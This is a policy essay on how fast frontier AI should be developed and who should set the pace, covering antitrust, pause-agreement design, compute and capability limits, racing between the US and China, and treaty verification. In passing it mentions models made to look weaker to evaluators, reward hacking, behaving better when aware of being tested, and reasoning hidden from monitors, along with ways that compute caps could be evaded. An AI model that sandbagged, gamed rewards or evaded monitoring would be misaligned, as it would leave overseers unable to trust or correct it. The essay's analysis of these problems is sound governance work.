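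In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow down needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance to legislation because agencies can withdraw it more easily once it is out of date. A third wanted neither and argued for regulating frontier AI in advance because developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

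The survey is more useful for learning the arguments than for estimating how many experts hold each view. The Chamber describes the balance of opinion without giving numbers. It also offered "exemption or guidance" as a single option, so a vote for that option doesn't show which one the expert wanted.

The routes suit different problems, and a government can use more than one. Guidance is enough to let developers share information about threats, and it could come within months. For a slowdown, a government rule is better than a waiver because it covers every developer and lets an elected legislature set the limit. Congress would have to pass either one, which weakens the best argument for a waiver, that Congress might take years to agree on a rule.

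### The case against letting companies set the pace

The consumers' lawsuit rests on the view that each company may restrain itself but may not agree with its rivals to do so. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, similarly argues that the companies don't need permission to slow down because they are already free to do it.

Sacks's argument is right about small steps. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer without any agreement, and any developer could move staff from capabilities to safety tomorrow. The argument is much less convincing for a long slowdown. In the two-firm game, a firm that waits alone gives up most of the market and removes only part of the danger. The argument would be stronger if customers or investors reliably rewarded the careful firm.

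The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doesn't want him to decide what to do about it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei's essay appeared. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also doesn't think embedded evaluators can do much without the backing of government penalties.

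Karpf's argument doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere, because a sincere executive still has to answer to investors and may come to believe that the safest plan is the one that suits the company. The argument is about who should set the pace, and it isn't an objection to slowing down. Amodei partly agrees, since he wrote in September that regulation of all US frontier developers would be the most effective method, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

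Other critics think the leading companies want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has a commercial interest too, but the concern is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss how fast to develop models can easily start discussing prices.

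An official could test whether a proposal is mainly about safety by looking at whom it restrains. If it would delay the leader's next model and leave smaller companies free to catch up, it is unlikely to be a disguised attempt to protect the leader. Critics are probably right that a proposal is meant to protect the leader if it would cost the leader nothing but require a start-up to hire fifty compliance staff.

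### Would fewer developers be safer?

Competition authorities normally try to keep several rivals in a market. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms put more of a fixed pool of resources into speed when there are more competitors, which suggests that keeping several rivals could make AI more dangerous. A government might conclude that it should let developers merge.

A simple example shows how much this might achieve. Suppose developers have equal budgets, which each divides between speed and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed, and the chance that its system is safe is the share of its budget spent on safety. If each developer cares only about winning with a safe system, *n* developers each spend (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1) of their budgets on speed, which is also the chance of disaster.

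| Number of developers | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 47% |

In a hypothetical example, merging five developers into three would reduce the risk only from 44% to 40%. A rule that stopped each of the five from spending more than 20% on speed would reduce it to 20%, and customers could still choose among five companies. In general, even two firms can race hard, so a government that relied on mergers might have to create a monopoly.

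An agreement would be easier to keep if there were fewer developers. If each has a 90% chance of keeping its word, all of them will do so 59% of the time in a group of five and 73% of the time in a group of three. Each developer would also have fewer rivals to watch.

But a monopolist with the most capable AI could have great power over its customers, and perhaps over the government meant to regulate it. It could also be careless in ways that competition would expose. When a developer insists that a safeguard is impossible, a rival that already uses it proves the developer wrong. Staff who distrust their employer can join a competitor or start one, as Amodei did when he left OpenAI to found Anthropic. If everyone depends on a single model, one flaw can affect them all at once.

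Weak rivalry would also reduce the pressure to fix faults that customers notice, such as agents that ignore instructions. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues doesn't show how these harms compare with the danger of a faster race. It holds total resources fixed, whereas a merged company might attract more investment than the separate companies did.

The case for fewer developers is therefore too weak to justify approving mergers in the name of safety. A regulator can relax an overly strict limit on pace much more easily than it can split up a dominant company. It makes more sense to keep the competitors and restrict only the dangerous kind of competition.

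### What a workable agreement needs

Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. These questions arise whether the companies write the terms under a waiver or a government imposes them.

The trigger for a pause should be an event that an outsider can confirm. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stop work on it and notify the others, which would then stop work on similar models. The test has to be accurate, because false alarms become more likely as more models are tested. If five developers test a total of 30 harmless models a year and each model has a 2% chance of failing, there is a 45% chance of at least one needless pause that year. Requiring a model to fail a second, independent test with the same false-alarm rate would reduce this to about 1%.

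A developer that has fallen behind could also exploit the trigger by submitting a model that is likely to fail, so that the leader has to stop. To prevent this, the auditor should check the other developers' models before extending the pause to them.

The agreement also needs a way to measure the pace of development. Computing power is relatively easy to count, but developers can get more out of the same amount as their methods improve. Amodei concedes that limits on such inputs may be "gameable", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Tests of capability measure what matters more directly. But a developer under such a limit has a reason to make its model look weaker than it is, so evaluators should also examine how much of the developer's own research the model does.

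A capability ceiling that regulators raise as safety improves protects the leading developer from competition less than a limit on how fast each developer's models may improve. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on a capability test and a rival model scores 80. If both may improve by 5% a year, they can reach 105 and 84 after one year, and the gap widens from 20 points to 21. If instead neither may exceed 105, the rival can catch up.

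Verification has to be quick. If secret training is worth $10 million a month to a company and inspectors take six months to notice, the company gains $60 million, and a smaller fine won't deter it even if inspectors always catch it. A data centre training a new model can look the same from outside as one answering users' questions, so inspectors need access to the company's records and staff. They should tell the other members only whether the company has complied, to protect trade secrets and keep competitors from using the inspections to share business plans.

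The inspectors' independence also needs checking. The American Conservative notes that METR receives funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic's rivals may be reluctant to trust METR's findings because of this link, though it doesn't show that the findings are biased. A government could avoid the problem by choosing the inspectors and paying them from a fee on all members.

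A safety pause could turn into a permanent cartel if the agreement does not specify how it ends. The agreement should state which test results allow work to resume, and it should expire after, say, six months unless a public authority renews it. It also needs a rule for what happens if a company outside the agreement catches up. Companies may refuse to join if they can never leave, so members should be able to withdraw. Requiring two or three months' notice would give the others some reassurance and time to respond.

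The public needs a say in how much progress to give up for safety, because a disaster or a delay would also harm people outside the companies. Officials should attend the companies' meetings and publish the terms of the agreement, and smaller developers should be able to object before the terms take effect. A regulator should be able to fine companies that break the agreement, and to end it if the companies start to discuss prices or customers.

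## Limiting the pace of AI across countries

A law that slows only American developers leaves those in other countries free to catch up. To slow everyone, governments would need a limit that each can verify for itself, because none will simply trust a rival to comply. They therefore have to decide what to measure before deciding how strict the limit should be.

### What to limit

| Limit on | How inspectors could check it | What it misses |
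|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Count the chips and how long they run | Better algorithms and data, which achieve more with the same chips |
| Measured capability | Test the models | Abilities nobody tests for, and models nobody declares |
| Automated AI research | Read logs and interview staff | Dangerous advances made by people |
| Release | Watch what goes on sale | Models that a company uses only internally |

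The gap in the last row is wide. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Anthropic published scores for three models it had not released. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The company's best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, and an internal model from November scored 186.3. A limit on releases would not have slowed work on the internal model or stopped Anthropic from using it to build the next one.

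### Why a compute cap has to keep falling

A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of operations used to train a model. It appeals to treaty drafters because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But according to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the number of operations developers need to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

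A government would have to divide its cap by six every year to keep capability constant. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. If the government left the cap at 10²⁶, two years later a developer could build a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations to build today.

The right schedule depends heavily on the rate of improvement, and estimates differ.

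| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after one year | Cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

The lowest rate is an earlier estimate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses. The highest comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. A commenter objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with far less compute. The objection matters for a cap, which has to restrain the most efficient developer, so the lower rates are probably the better guide.

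Many current models would fall below a cap of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish added that a threshold of 10²⁶ had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for rules on large developers. At a sixfold yearly gain, the lower threshold would offset only about 15 months of progress.

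The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on counting compute, because small, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that "most" means the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. That is a fair reading, but if efficiency keeps improving, it only means the problem will arrive later.

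Developers also gain from better data, which a count of operations doesn't measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs 3.7 times. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the cap discussed here, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. If they hold, a ban that covered research into algorithms but not data would miss most of the gains.

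Researchers also need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this link and find that slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. This favours limiting a developer's total compute over limiting the compute used in each training run. However, their model excludes the case that most worries supporters of pacing, in which AI rapidly improves its own software without more chips.

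### Measuring the model instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as a gauge that also captures better algorithms and data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

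Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI may not be far from that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The company's internal model from November had a loss of 0.732. Reaching 0.70 from there would take about 17 months at the old rate and about two and a half months at the new one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration to long-term research as well as investment in compute, so a regulator who counted only operations would have seen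 only part of it.

The figures warrant some caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden bend in the curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text. Developers also differ in how they split text into units and what data they train on, so one company's 0.75 isn't comparable with another's.

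Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praises loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to reason and carry out tasks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
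|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Developers can also easily distort loss. Kaplan's examples, as summarised by 凤凰网, include changing how training winds down or adding a second training objective. Such changes can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To get a lower capability score, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie to its evaluators, which is riskier.

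Kaplan also worries that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in Anthropic's automated tests, with the misbehaviour score falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Pachocki worries instead that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down. Both dangers are plausible, and neither company has shown which is greater.

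A limit on the capability score itself would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's internal models scored 175.8 in August and 186.3 in November, a rise of 3.5 points a month. If a regulator had allowed only one point a month, the company would have taken ten and a half months instead of three to reach the November score. The regulator would still need other tests, since a single index can rise slowly while a dangerous skill such as hacking improves fast. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

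### Slowing automated research

Some companies already publish figures on that last point. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic estimates that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and takes part in more than 90%. Anthropic also reported that it used 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of July.

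METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted much of the report. McCandlish argued that the details could show others how to go faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is reasonable, but it exposes a difficulty for any treaty, because the evidence inspectors need most is also what a rival would most like to have.

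One way to slow the cycle is to make developers wait before they use a new model to build its successor. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days between generations. If a new generation takes 120 days, the 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12%, and Amodei's proposal would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait.

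Anthropic's six-week training delay has the same limitation. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### The case for racing

People who want their country to race usually accept that AI is dangerous. They argue that a rival state would not stop just because theirs did, and that whoever builds superintelligence first will set the rules for everyone else. On this view, a democracy that holds back would leave the danger in place and let an authoritarian government decide how the technology is used.

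*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes two well-known versions of the argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Amodei wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". That year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach artificial general intelligence first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

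*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) opposes racing but estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China then paused too, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

### Why winning might not make a country safe

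Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is a bad idea if the racers' own assumptions are true. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, other nuclear powers would see an American project as a threat to their survival. Before the project was finished, they might attack its data centres or chip factories by hacking or with conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. A country could avoid this risk only if its rivals failed to grasp what was at stake or thought they could still win the race, or if it kept an enormous project secret.

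A country that finished the project would have to control the AI it had built. The military advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved very fast, because otherwise rivals could keep up. But people are also most likely to lose control of an AI when it is improving fast. An AI strong enough to defeat a foreign army would also endanger its owner's army. If its owners did control it, a small group would hold so much power at home that democracy might not survive.

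The paper concludes that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if it could be sure the others were doing the same. This is the coordination game from the two-firm example, and here too inspections could be enough to stop the race.

The argument works well against anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would be an ultimate weapon, but much less well against someone who expects AI to strengthen a country's economy and army gradually. Katzke and Futerman reply that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, but as of late 2026 the two are hard to separate. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, yet the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell chatbots and programming tools, and they use the same models for both purposes.

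### Why states might race anyway

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, asks why the United States and China keep speeding up AI development when both acknowledge the danger. Tan models two states competing to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins both states no matter who caused it.

In a simplified example with invented figures, deploying costs 10 and has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each state loses 1,000. Otherwise, the first state to deploy gains 100 and the second gains nothing. The expected payoff is 70 − 300 − 10 = −240 for the first state and −300 for the second. Going first is better by 60, although both states would be far better off if neither deployed.

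If the loss from the catastrophe were 10,000 instead, the two figures would be −2,940 and −3,000. Going first would still be better by 60, because the shared loss is in both figures and cancels out. Tan therefore expects that "warning shots", meaning smaller disasters, would not slow the race.

A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30% if it deploys first but 40% if the rival does. The payoff from deploying second falls to −400, so the advantage of going first rises from 60 to 160. Tan calls this "benevolent preemption" and finds it in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman.

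In the original example, waiting would become worthwhile if a penalty of more than 200 fell only on the state that caused the catastrophe. It would also become worthwhile if the states split the benefits equally, which would make going first worth −275 and coming second −265. Sharing the benefits looks more practical, because a superpower would be hard to fine, especially after a global catastrophe.

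The cancellation depends on the rival deploying if the first state doesn't. If each state would hold back as long as the other did, the right comparison is between −240 and 0, and a worse catastrophe is again a reason to wait. Events in 2026, such as OpenAI's training pause after the break-in at Hugging Face, also count against the claim about warning shots, at least for companies.

### How much of its lead the United States would lose

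Amodei accepts a version of the racers' first point, writing that pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* that Anthropic puts its lead over the big Chinese developers at 6 to 12 months.

Each month of American delay would shrink that lead by less than a month, because Chinese developers learn from American models. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, they train their models on answers from American ones, adopt methods that others have already shown to work, and buy older training data cheaply. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

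These estimates start from computing power. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much as their Chinese rivals, and the think tank IFP expects this to give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three months. By that rule, American developers would lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half their compute, and nearly all of it if they gave up three quarters. The loss might be smaller in practice, since Chinese developers would have less to copy.

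Delaying the release of finished models should reduce the American lead even less than slowing development would. If copying American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay each release by six months, the Chinese companies also wait six months longer for a model to copy. But capabilities would keep growing inside the American companies, so the delay would protect the lead without slowing AI development.

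The estimates could soon be out of date. American developers now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. China may fall further behind if that lasts, but it may not, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and Chinese developers seem to have copied the most in programming. In September Anthropic disclosed that Alibaba had run a campaign of 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

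ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its developers without an agreement with China. This is convincing for delays of a few months, but much less convincing for the long halt that people who fear extinction want, because China would eventually close even a 14-month lead.

### Export controls

US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China help preserve this lead. Amodei wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" to give democracies "the breathing room we need". The controls can also support a treaty, because inspectors can count chips more easily when few suppliers can make them. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes encouraging countries to sign by letting only signatories buy advanced hardware and receive technical help.

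Export controls on chips can also make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. If China expects the controls to last regardless of what it does, it has less reason to accept inspections and more reason to build its own chip industry, which inspectors would find harder to monitor. China is unlikely to welcome an offer to slow down that aims to keep it as far behind as possible.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that controls would ever persuade American officials to slow down. People in Washington told her that the country should get further ahead first, but nobody could say how far ahead would be enough. She writes that Chinese models have trailed in repeated evaluations, yet commentators keep describing China as catching up. Some policies meant to widen the gap would also speed up American AI, including by letting it improve itself, which is what pacing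 is supposed to prevent.

A government could answer Qian's objection by naming the figure in advance. It might commit to spending two months on extra safety work whenever independent tests put its lead above six months. It could also offer to relax specific controls in return for specific inspections, so that China would gain from each step.

### A treaty to forestall superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher and his co-authors at the institute drafted the full text of a treaty in November 2025. They think the halt might have to last decades.

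The United States and China would lead an executive council, which could later admit other powers. A technical body would coordinate limits and inspections, but each of the two countries could also check on the other by its own means. A small council can change the rules quickly when technology changes, but most countries would have to follow rules they had little part in writing.

**Limits on training.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

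If efficiency improves sixfold each year, then after about two and a half years a training run at this limit could do what 10²⁶ operations can do today. The council would therefore have to lower the limit or stop the efficiency gains.

**Limits on research.** For this reason the treaty would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. The research ban is the weakest part of the plan, because a new algorithm can begin as a few pages of notes, and a government that wanted to cheat could keep a small team's work secret. The ban would also restrict some ordinary university work on machine learning.

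**Tracking chips.** Members would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence and inspections, and track new ones from the factory onward. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster just below the 16-chip limit could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but it would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. Someone who linked 100 such clusters could reach the ban's threshold in about a week, so inspectors would have to look for groups of small sites as well as large ones.

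Members would respond to a breach with sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. The threat of disruption is credible against a small country. It is less credible against the United States or China because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Each of these two countries would probably comply mainly because the other would otherwise start racing again.

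Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They add that inspections could leak secrets and that some governments might abuse the powers the treaty gave them. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. A reader who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably decide that decades without better medical or scientific AI would do more harm.

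They also wrote that there was no political will for such a treaty, and that progress in AI could make the treaty less effective. Some of that progress has now happened. They wanted AI development to stop before AI could automate AI research, and Claude already leads a quarter of that research at Anthropic.

### What inspectors can and cannot verify

Large data centres are the easiest for inspectors to find because they use a great deal of power and their chips come from a few suppliers. It is harder to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to report this, but member countries would first have to develop them. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access, which a government may refuse at a facility that also does military work.

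*Keep the Future Human* proposes that AI hardware report its use directly to an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. The agency could lower the compute cap as algorithms improved, a useful power that the regulator in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not have had.

Verification also gets harder over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that if training efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the number needed would fall from 10,000 to the treaty's limit of 16 in a little over three and a half years. Inspectors who start by watching only the biggest sites will have to watch more and more small ones.

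Chip counts also don't measure how capable a model is. Embedded evaluators could test unreleased models, as Kaplan suggests, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose theirs voluntarily and from organisations they trust. China would probably not accept METR's findings about an American model, or let METR into a Chinese laboratory. Each country might instead send its own experts to run agreed tests on the other's models, with the host controlling the computers and the visitors seeing only the scores.

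The US and Chinese governments could begin with narrower agreements. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would be a similar step. Neither side has to give up an advantage it wants under such agreements, so they are easier to reach, but they are a poor test of whether either side would accept a limit on pace. A shared channel for reporting escaped AI agents would be a slightly better test, because each side would have to admit its own failures.

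### Limits on pace in American law

Two proposals in Congress would limit the pace of AI development within the United States, but neither is law. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

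| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | The rate of improvement, if the government decides to | Superintelligence, its precursors and advanced development |
| Can developers continue? | Yes, more slowly | Not with advanced AI during the pause |
| Main difficulty | Choosing a measure that developers can't distort | Defining which systems count |

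A limit on growth is easier to adjust, because the regulator can change it without a new law if a safety method improves or a rival country catches up. But this also lets companies lobby for a higher limit every year. Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers would by then need only about one-fifteenth of the compute for the same capability.

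A ban is harder to weaken quietly, but its effect depends on which traits it lists. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the Sanders–Casar bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, companies would fight in court over ordinary products, delaying rulings on the most dangerous research.

In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The effect of this ban would also depend on its wording. Claude takes part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research, so a ban on any use of AI in AI research would stop nearly all of the company's current work. A ban that applied only when no person oversaw the research would stop almost none of it, because a company could keep one employee to approve whatever the AI proposed. As a middle course, legislators could require people to understand and approve each major change to a training method, and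 have evaluators check how often those people reject a change.

The United States would lose some of its lead under either bill if China did not slow down too. A growth limit could include a clause that loosens it when a foreign developer comes within, say, three months of US developers, although Anthropic's safety policy shows how such clauses let the least careful competitor set the standard. Congress could instead offer to tighten the limit if China adopts the same limit and lets inspectors verify its compliance.
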